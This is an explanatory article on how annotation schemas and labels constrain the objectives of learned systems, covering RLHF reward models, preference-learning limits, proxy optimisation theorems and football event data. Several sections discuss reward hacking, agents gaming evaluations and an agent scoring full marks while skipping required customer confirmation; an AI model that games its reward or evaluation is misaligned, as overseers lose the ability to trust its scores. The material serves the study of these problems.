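# How Annotation Schemas Limit the Objectives a Learned System Can Represent

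## How labels become the objective of a learned system

An annotation schema is the fixed set of categories, scales and instructions that people or programs use to record behaviour for machine learning. Each recorded value is a label, for example "tackle" in a log of a football match, a diagnosis code in a hospital record, "hate speech" on a social media post, or "answer A is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. Engineers use these labels to build a learned system's objective, the quantity that training increases or decreases. If the schema has no place for something people care about, it can enter the system only by another route. Determining how much this restricts what a system can learn takes both logic and experiment.

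Many schemas are taxonomies, sets of named categories often arranged in levels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a large collection of labelled web pages, defines a taxonomy as a finite set of categories, each with its own finite list of labels. Every document gets one primary label from each list and may get a second. The designers fix the lists in advance so they can train a single classifier on them. A list of m labels therefore allows m² entries (m primary labels, each with one of the m − 1 others or with no second label). However varied the documents are, the number of distinct descriptions is finite, and two documents with the same entries cannot be told apart by their labels.

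Designers usually add a residual category for anything the named categories do not fit, because no list covers every case. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, gives "none of the above", "not applicable" and "etc." as examples, and observes that most surveys have at least one. An omitted attribute is something people care about that no label in the schema records. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about, as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to represent how ill the patient is.

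### One conversation and three ways to record it

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are language models that talk to a customer and operate a company's database. A second language model plays the customer. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The script also describes Davis as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

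In such a conversation, the agent may be patient or abrupt, may explain the shop's rule or merely apply it, and may ask for confirmation or go straight ahead. The record includes very little of this. A program checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome (the bottle returned, nothing exchanged) and whether the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product. How the agent treated a sad customer is an omitted attribute. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could issue the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still score 1. They accepted this because the check is fast and avoids noisy human judgement.

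Human annotators with a longer form would record other things about a reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes such a form. Contractors gave each reply a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and eleven yes/no marks, including "Inappropriate for customer assistant", "Hallucination" and "Expresses moral judgment". An abrupt reply to Davis could lose points for quality, though the form has no entry for kindness.

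A schema can also be as small as one question. In *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling the runs of AI agents, a language model proposed the question "Was this step correct?" The possible answers were Yes, No and Irrelevant, with a rule to pick No only for a clear mistake.

The three schemas differ in four choices that every designer of a schema has to make.

| Choice | Database check | Contractors' form | Step labels |
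|---|---|---|---|
| Which units count as an event | A whole conversation | One reply | One step of an agent's run |
| Which categories exist | Correct database, required strings | Overall quality and eleven named features | Correctness |
| Which scale | 0 or 1 | 1 to 7, and yes/no | Yes, No, Irrelevant |
| What the annotator is shown and asked | A program reads the database and the agent's messages | A contractor reads a prompt and a reply, and infers what the user wanted | An annotator reads the run and applies the rule on clear mistakes |

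The unit of annotation determines which parts of an output training can reward or penalize. An outcome label applies to the final result, while process labels apply to each step that led to it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model trained on outcome labels for mathematics gets no signal about reasoning errors on the way to a correct answer.

Categories tend to follow what annotators can judge. InstructGPT's contractors at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower proxies, such as whether the text denigrated a protected class. The number of labels allowed per item is also a substantive choice. According to *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a designer who requires one label per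 item must also decide which feature takes priority when several are present, and people have to set that rule because it cannot be derived from the data.

The scale determines how much of the difference between two conversations appears in their scores. Davis's agent gets 0 whether a conversation goes wrong at the start or at the last step. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes another measure for this kind of task, the proportion of expected actions that the agent carried out, which distinguishes the two cases.

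InstructGPT's contractors were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those users intended. They were also told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models, so the same reply could deserve a different label at each stage.

Designers usually make all four choices early. *Annotrace* criticizes existing tools for requiring a set of labels before the annotator has read anything. Later changes can take a lot of work. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of software that extracts data from scientific papers, contrasts classifiers trained on labelled examples with large language models. Adding a category to such a classifier generally means relabelling the examples and retraining. A large language model can take the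 schema in its written instructions, so changing the schema means editing a few lines.

### From labels to a score

The simplest use of labels is supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with a label. Suppose contractors have marked thousands of replies "yes" or "no" for "inappropriate for customer assistant". A model takes a reply as input and outputs a probability p that the mark is "yes". The loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label, is −log p if the contractor marked "yes" and −log(1 − p) if the contractor marked "no". Human judgement affects this loss only through the label. If the model gives the contractor's mark a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it gives 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss.

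For qualities that are hard to define, developers of language models rely more on preference data, which are labels indicating which of two or more outputs is better. Lambert notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In an early experiment reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators saw four candidate texts, and each label consisted only of the number of the text they chose.

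Preference labels say nothing directly about how good a single reply is. To get a score for each reply, developers train a reward model, a model fitted to labels so that its scores can then train another model. Take two possible replies to Davis. Reply A gives both sums, acknowledges that money is tight and asks whether to go ahead. Reply B gives both sums and announces that the refund is on its way. The reward model assigns them scores r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the scores into a prediction:

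P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training raises the score of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1.

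Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. A reply can also win without being good, since both candidates may be wrong and one less so. The label also leaves out the annotator's reason. Reply A may have won because it was kind, asked for confirmation or was longer, and a single comparison cannot show which. Over many comparisons, the reward model learns whatever features of the text predict the choices, including features that no one thought to name.

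Some of what annotators record is never used in the training loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on those pairs alone. They used the contractors' quality scores and yes/no marks to evaluate the finished models. Lambert describes other early work in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and the developers reduced it to a binary choice before training.

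### From a score to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the scores into behaviour. Lambert sets out the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model. In the last step the language model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity that this step maximises, averaged over prompts x and replies y, is

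r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply and π₀(y | x) is the probability that it had before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. With β at 0.1, making a reply ten times as probable as before costs 0.23 points of reward.

Developers hold the model back in this way because the reward is a proxy for the quality that users experience. Under heavy optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while that quality peaks and then declines. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

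By 2026 RLHF had become one part of a longer training sequence. Developers now reward answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that are marked separately and combined into a score. Language models do much of the annotating, at less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a human. These models still follow a schema, which is the question and criteria in their prompt.

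The database check that recorded Davis's conversation can also serve as a training reward. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service voice agent using the check from a successor to Yao and colleagues' test. This check multiplies up to five yes/no components. Most concern the database, the agent's actions and the required strings, though one can cover a written statement such as "the agent confirmed the refund". *SpeechGym* says the reward reads "never how the interaction was conducted".

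The agent attempted each task four times, and the algorithm favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the four. At first, only 16% of these groups gave the algorithm anything to learn from, because the agent usually failed all four attempts and none scored above the average. Fan and colleagues then added a process label that gave 0.1 for each successful database operation and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one, and the share of usable groups rose to 99.6%. On a separately built test, the trained agent's success rate rose from 24% to 53%.

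Labels can also shape a system's behaviour without training, when a company uses them to compare several versions and keeps the best. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) covers an agent that helps customers with overdue loans, whose position is similar to Davis's. The evaluators did have a category for empathy failures, and the deployed version's rate of these failures was 11.32 percentage points lower than the control's.

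### Three claims about omitted attributes

The statement that a schema limits a system's objective can mean three different things, and people often run them together.

An attribute that the schema omits cannot be stated in the labels. With a database check, for example, no combination of values means "the agent was kind". But an attribute with no name on the form may still influence the labels. If annotators prefer reply A for its kindness, their choices record kindness, mixed with everything else they liked. An attribute is omitted in the strict sense only if changing it alone would leave every label the same.

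The labels also cannot be used to tell apart objectives that differ only in an omitted attribute. Suppose one shop wants its agents to complete returns, and a second wants them to complete returns and be kind. If both use the database check, they give a 1 to exactly the same conversations, and no one could tell from any amount of this data which shop it came from. This too follows almost directly from the meaning of "omitted", provided the labels are the only evidence.

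The strongest claim is that training cannot affect an omitted attribute. This is an empirical claim that definitions alone cannot settle. Training changes a model's behaviour broadly, so kindness may rise or fall along with whatever earns reward. A kind agent might get the order number from a customer more often, or might use up its allotted steps on pleasantries. The following sections test the claim on football event data, medical codes, moderation categories and the data used to train language models.

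Early evidence against it comes from the voice agent. After training, Fan and colleagues found it asking callers to spell their names, retrying a search with a corrected spelling, and switching to another search key when the first one failed. The reward has no term for any of these habits, but they all help complete the task. They therefore show only that training can produce unlabelled behaviour that serves a labelled goal. Kindness to a sad customer may not serve such a goal, so it is harder to predict how the same training would affect it.

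## What can be proved about a fixed set of labels

If two behaviours always receive the same label, no objective computed from the labels alone can rank one above the other. The proof takes a few lines. Stronger conclusions, such as the claim that training on an incomplete schema will damage whatever the schema omits, depend on assumptions about how an agent divides its effort and how far it optimises. Several researchers have proved such results, but real training only partly meets their assumptions.

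### Behaviours that share a label

Mei Davis's conversation with the shop's agent could go four ways. The agent either completes the return or fails to, and it is either kind or abrupt. The database check gives 1 to both completed returns and 0 to both failures.

Let L(b) denote the label of behaviour b. A reward computed from the label has the form g(L(b)), where g is any rule that turns labels into numbers. Both completed returns earn g(1), and both failures earn g(0). Rewarding the kind completed return more than the abrupt one would require g(1) to be greater than g(1), which is impossible. A loss computed from many examples at once has the same limitation, because swapping a kind conversation for an abrupt one with the same label changes none of the numbers that enter the loss.

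People could rank these four conversations in 75 different ways, counting ties. A reward based on the check can produce only three of those rankings: completed returns above failures, failures above completed returns, or all four tied. The voice-agent training described earlier would have the same limit if the final check were the only reward. When all four attempts complete the task, none scores above the average, so training doesn't favor a kind attempt over an abrupt one.

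A more detailed schema could also record kindness, using four labels instead of two. Merging these labels can reproduce the simpler ones, so every objective that the simple schema allows remains available. The simple labels cannot be turned back into the detailed ones, because a rule that takes only the label as input cannot turn the label 1 into "completed kindly" for one conversation and "completed abruptly" for another. Statistics about the whole group do not restore the detail either. If a survey shows that agents are kind in 70% of completed returns, a developer can attach 0.7 to every such conversation, but the kind and abrupt ones still receive the same value.

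Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply this reasoning to systems that infer a reward from data such as expert demonstrations or comparisons. Several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. The paper compares sources of data by which changes to the reward leave the data unaffected. Pairwise comparisons, for example, fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that such comparisons therefore cannot show whether a model meets an absolute standard, such as an average score of 0.7. A requirement to beat an earlier model by some margin does not have this problem, because any amount added to all the scores for a prompt cancels when one model's score is subtracted from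 the other's.

The proof limits what the labels contribute, but a learned scorer can still treat two behaviours differently because a reward model takes the whole conversation as input. After training, it might predict a 97% chance of success for the kind completed return and 91% for the abrupt one. Perfect training would bring both predictions to 100%, but training stops earlier, and new conversations have no labels. The gap may reflect a pattern in the examples, if kind agents happened to complete more returns, or something the model had already learned from other text, even though nobody labelled any conversation for kindness. When the program's check is itself the reward, there is no such gap because both conversations score exactly 1.

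Merging can also happen inside the model. Reward models commonly convert a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the score from that list. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from the fact that two replies with the same representation must get the same score. A schema that records a difference between replies therefore doesn't help a model whose representation omits that difference.

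### Rewarding behaviour that has no label

An attribute without a label can still earn reward if it improves things that do have labels. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) shows when this is possible. In its model, an agent, such as a student, divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The actions raise features, such as a test mark and a homework mark, with constant or diminishing returns. An evaluator sees the features but not the actions, and announces a rule that turns the features into a score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that higher features never lower the score and that the agent can always gain by raising at least one of them. The agent then chooses the split of effort that scores highest.

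Whether any such rule can reward a given action depends on the shortest mix of actions that raises every feature at least as much as one hour of that action does. If that mix takes less than an hour, no monotone rule works, because the agent can switch to the mix without lowering any feature and use the time saved to raise them all further. If no mix takes less than an hour, some rule does work, and a linear one (a weighted sum of the features) is enough. The proof uses duality in linear optimisation. The search for the shortest mix has a dual problem, a search for weights, and both have the same optimal value. When the shortest mix takes a full hour, the dual problem supplies weights that make the wanted action the agent's best choice.

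Kleinberg and Raghavan give a classroom example. Suppose an hour of study adds 1 point to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. A student can match an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. No weighting of the two scores makes studying the best use of the hour. If the test has weight w and the homework 1 − w, an hour of study adds 1 point to the grade, an hour of cheating adds 3w, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). At least one of the shortcuts always adds 1.5 points or more.

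More elaborate grading does not help. If the grade is the lower of the two marks, ten hours of study earn 10 points, while five hours of each shortcut earn 15. A teacher could abandon monotone rules and mark down suspiciously high results, but 3 hours 20 minutes of each shortcut produce the same marks as ten hours of study, so every rule gives both the same grade.

If the shortcuts add 1.5 points an hour instead of 3, matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, which is longer than the hour. With equal weights, study is worth 1 point an hour and each shortcut 0.75, so the student studies. The same is true for any test weight between one third and two thirds. Cheating is still the quickest way to raise the test mark alone, but study raises both marks at once.

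The teacher can also keep the 3-point shortcuts and add an oral exam that only study improves, again by 1 point an hour. No mix of shortcuts can then replace study. With half the weight on the oral exam and a quarter on each of the other two marks, an hour of study raises the weighted average by 1 point, and an hour on either shortcut raises it by 0.75. Study can still win if the added marks have shortcuts too. If the course had four marks, each with its own 3-point shortcut, equal weights would favour study because each shortcut raises only one of the four.

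None of these records has an entry for study. An incomplete schema can therefore reward an omitted attribute if it raises the recorded features more efficiently than anything else does. For example, kindness that helps the agent get Davis's order number earns reward only if a curt agent would take longer to get it.

In the model, the agent knows the rule and finds the best split of effort. A language model in training does neither. It makes attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, so a shortcut that never turns up in any attempt has no effect, however well it would score. The impossibility result therefore describes where long optimisation would lead, and a particular training run may stop well before that. Good feature weights offer no guarantee either, since a language model can settle into a shortcut before it has tried the better behaviour. The evaluator also has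 to know how fast each action raises each feature, and can't account for a shortcut nobody has thought of. Payment by diagnosis code, discussed in a later section, is a real case of effort moving towards what the record contains.

Some of the conclusions change with the setting. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) summarises two extensions. Over several rounds, an evaluator can reward a wider range of behaviour if real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming does not. When there are many agents who convert effort into features at different rates, nonlinear rules can do better than linear ones. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) studied pass/fail decisions, in which the agent aims only to clear a threshold. They found that agents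 unsure of the rule favour features with high expected importance and low uncertainty, which may not be the ones the evaluator wants them to improve.

### When attributes compete for resources

Study helps both marks, so rewarding the marks can also reward study. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a less favourable case, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world that all draw on the same limited resources. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible. Lowering one attribute always frees resources for the others, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

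They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best combination is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy objective, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then reduces diversity and well-being to zero and raises the other two to √50, or about 7.07 each, for a total of about 14.1.

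The proxy can look successful for a long time before this happens. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a value of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly towards revenue and quality, the value climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises steadily from 2 to 14.1.

In this example the loss stops at 14.1 because of the floor at zero. Theorem 2's condition for unlimited loss is that, for every value of u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings the value down to that level. The proof takes the state with the highest proxy score among those worth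 at least u. If the floor is low enough, the robot can still raise the score from there by lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside that set, and a robot that keeps optimising has to leave it.

To illustrate unlimited loss, suppose the exponentials of the four attributes (e raised to the power of each) can add up to at most 4, so that the balanced optimum has every attribute at 0. A limit on the sum of squares would not work, because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources again. If the proxy mentions two attributes and the floor is −10, the robot raises those two to about 0.69 each and drops the others to −10, for a total of about −18.6. With a floor of −100, the total is about −198.6, although the mentioned attributes barely gain from the lower floor. Unlimited loss therefore requires an unmentioned attribute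 that can become extremely bad and that keeps freeing at least a small amount of resources as it falls. An agent's manners in a returns conversation probably have a floor, because there is a limit to how rude an agent can be. The customer's finances and safety have a much lower floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when these attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to update the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, the person names the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource. In the recommendation example these are the scarcest, so a designer who starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of the other two attributes would name revenue and quality,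 then stop the robot when all four reach 5. Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement if the steps are small enough and the robot does not waste resources. If the robot could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

Updating the proxy requires someone to track the attributes it omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, community well-being is omitted because it is extremely hard to measure. Their remedy therefore helps with an attribute that is too expensive to label all the time but can be checked occasionally, and does little for one that no one observes.

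The assumption that matters most for language models is that the robot optimises the proxy completely. Developers usually stop earlier, and they penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. This penalty limits the damage, but according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the loss from using a proxy in place of the true reward grows exponentially as developers weaken the penalty to get a higher score.

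*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes another assumption, that the proxy alone determines behaviour. It adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. In the adapted model, an AI agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to goals it has already absorbed from its developers. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, that the evaluation covers one of them, and that each source of motivation counts for half. The evaluated quality then has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 8 of 10 units of effort on the evaluated quality and 2 on the other. Total quality is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best. If the evaluation alone drove the agent, all the effort would go to the evaluated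 quality and the loss would be 29%.

So the omitted quality suffers in this model but does not collapse. Wang and Huang add that the effect weakens when the same effort improves several qualities, as careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence. They present their axioms as undeniable, but the result also needs a fixed budget, where more effort on one quality leaves less for another. Training, however, can make a model more capable and so improve several qualities at once, and a sympathetic sentence to Davis takes very little effort. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

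Wang and Huang also argue that fixed evaluation falls behind as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The argument holds as long as many of the pairs do interact. Their claim that a reward model with a single score covers only one dimension of quality is less convincing, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's weighted sums are also single scores and can reward several features at once. The coverage of a single score depends on which attributes affect it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which developers reduce a complex human goal to an evaluator with few dimensions and then optimise against it.

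### What comparisons leave out

Preference data raise a separate problem. Even if annotators consider every attribute, their labels are ordinal, meaning they show which option is better but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, asked how much this matters with unlimited comparisons and an annotator who never makes mistakes.

The paper treats a language model after its initial training as a collection of strategies, such as answering directly or checking and revising each step. Further training only determines which strategy the model applies to which query. There are far more queries than the model can tell apart, so it often has to use one strategy for many of them. The table gives one possible set of values for the paper's example, in which a model must use a single strategy for three queries.

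| Strategy | Value on query 1 | Value on query 2 | Value on query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column shows the Borda count, a voting rule that, on each query, gives a strategy one point for every rival it beats. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Standard preference learning would therefore select A, even though C is worth more. C doesn't come first on any query, and the comparisons do not show how narrowly it loses.

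A different algorithm would not solve this. If C's values were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, its total would drop to 1.1 and A would be the best strategy, but every comparison would come out the same. The two situations have the same labels, so no algorithm can choose C in one and A in the other.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the loss can be much larger. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from noiseless comparisons, there is some set of values for which the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so going from 25 strategies to 100 doubles the bound. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how common such values are in practice.

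Zhao and colleagues studied a practical example, backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider an earlier step. Like strategy C, backtracking may be a good general habit that loses many individual comparisons. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports one step of the argument, that comparisons can count against a useful habit. However, they did not train a model on these preferences, and the annotator was not human.

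Real annotators are inconsistent, and their inconsistency can be informative. If 95% of people prefer the first reply in one comparison and only 55% do in another, the preference in the first comparison is probably stronger. The Bradley-Terry formula relies on this when it turns choice frequencies into score differences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied a population whose members have different values and each choose according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. When the model isn't constrained to stay close to its starting point, the worst-case loss depends on how sharply people's choices follow their values and no longer grows with the number of options.

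Some loss is still unavoidable. Suppose that a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and that each person supplies a single comparison. Under Gölz and colleagues' bound, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average value. Standard RLHF does worse. When the model must stay close to its starting point, RLHF's worst-case loss can grow exponentially as people more reliably choose the option they value more. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates without fitting a single score, stays close to the unavoidable minimum. RLHF's additional loss therefore comes from how it uses the labels.

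All this depends on noise having a known relation to strength of preference. Zhao and colleagues show that under another version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning is proportional to value itself, the worst-case loss grows with the full number of strategies. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would also prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so the formula assigns the two improvements almost the same importance. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, which is not enough to measure a frequency.

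Comparisons that don't record how much better a reply is can favour the worse model. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and another improves two less important answers by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They proved that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always choose the best available model. To measure amounts, they asked people how much they would pay for the better reply, and collected over 25,000 of these judgements. They argue that the amounts clustered more tightly than the Bradley-Terry model would predict. The evidence is indirect, because they pooled many different pairs, while Bradley-Terry's assumption about noise concerns repeated judgements of the same pair.

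A few labels that record amounts may be enough. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a constant factor, and the number of such labels it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Developers can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer a reply, as in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). A later section covers how such formats perform in training.

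Comparisons can also mislead when they come from people in different circumstances. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In their example, 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.1 units of value by seeing it, while the other 20% gain 1 unit. Showing the information is worth 0.12 units on average, but 80% of the labels come from users who prefer not to see it, so the reward model learns to penalise it.

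Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning still ranks options by their average value despite hidden context if the resulting variation is independent and follows the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. Random carelessness might meet this condition, but income does not, because it matters for the Pell Grant reply and hardly at all for most others. They also showed that, in general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

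When annotators disagree, their combined preferences may not form a consistent ranking. If three equal groups rank three replies in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two thirds of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score. Dong and colleagues proved that a more detailed representation reduces the loss from merging distinct replies but can expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A scorer of unlimited flexibility would do no worse with extra detail, because it could leave that detail unused. The rise in loss beyond the intermediate level must therefore come from limits on the scorers or on how they were fitted.

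Inconsistent labels can at least show that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and trained reward models without indicating which criterion applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the one trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

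They also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. The text of the replies could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined. The drop showed that an unrecorded factor was affecting the labels, but not which factor. When they scored each reply by the low end of its predicted range, the better of two versions scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. This method works only because the missing factor made the labels disagree, so it cannot detect an attribute that never changes any label.

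## The same match recorded as events and as player positions

Professional football matches are often recorded in two ways. Event data list named actions, mostly on the ball, each with a time, place, player and outcome. Tracking data give the positions of all the players and the ball many times a second. *Automatic event detection in football using tracking data* (Vidal-Codina, Evans and colleagues, 2022) puts a match at about 3,000 events or roughly 3 million tracking points. There are so many tracking points because cameras locate 22 players and the ball 25 times a second for 90 minutes.

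Both records describe the same play, so researchers can change the schema while the behaviour stays the same. Defending is a good test case because much of it consists of standing where an opponent would like to pass, which most event data do not record.

### How a match becomes a list of actions

Event data come from people who watch the match and enter each action by hand. This takes judgement, and Vidal-Codina and colleagues report differences of 10–15% between analysts. The companies that sell the data also define events differently. Opta assigns a shot one of four event types, depending on its result. Wyscout enters a duel between two players as two events and does not record exactly where a shot ended.

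Some of these differences are historical. *Actions Speak Louder than Goals* (Decroos, Bransen and colleagues, 2019) explains that providers usually keep new formats compatible with old ones, so they cannot undo poor early choices. Providers also serve broadcasters and newspapers, whose needs differ from those of machine-learning researchers. A program written for one company's data will not work on another's.

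Decroos and colleagues therefore designed a common format, SPADL (Soccer Player Action Description Language), and released software that converts data from Opta, Wyscout and a third provider, StatsBomb. SPADL describes every action with the same nine attributes: start time, end time, start location, end location, player, team, action type, body part and result. A row for one of Lionel Messi's passes would record when and where the pass started and ended, followed by "Messi", "Barcelona", "pass", "foot" and "success". There are 21 possible action types, including tackles, clearances and throw-ins, and up to four body parts and six results.

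The common format, SPADL, loses some detail. Opta often specifies the type of foul, for example, but SPADL omits such optional details because most learning algorithms need the same fields for every action. Nobody can reverse this coarsening from the SPADL file alone. SPADL also keeps only actions on the ball, so it drops events such as the end of the match.

### The value of an action

Decroos and colleagues used SPADL to build VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities), which scores every action by how much it changes a team's prospects. For the team of the player who acts, the value is

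V = (change in the chance of scoring) − (change in the chance of conceding)

where both chances refer to the next ten actions. Suppose a pass raises the team's chance of scoring from 0.03 to 0.05 and lowers its chance of conceding from 0.010 to 0.006. Its value is 0.02 + 0.004, or 0.024 goals. A player's rating is the sum of the values of that player's own actions, scaled to 90 minutes.

Decroos and colleagues estimated these chances with two classifiers trained on several seasons of Wyscout data. Each training example describes the three most recent actions and the current score. The first classifier's label is 1 if the team with the ball scored within the next ten actions and 0 otherwise. The second classifier's label is 1 if that team conceded within the next ten actions and 0 otherwise. About 1.5% of examples are positive for scoring and about 0.5% for conceding.

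VAEP can value passes in subtle ways even though no one labels which passes are good. Late in a match against Real Madrid in 2017, Messi dribbled into the penalty area and then passed the ball backwards, away from the crowd in front of the goal. VAEP valued the pass at +0.09 because it raised Barcelona's chance of scoring from 0.08 to 0.17. Aleix Vidal then scored, and his shot was valued at the remaining +0.83. A miss would have been valued at −0.17.

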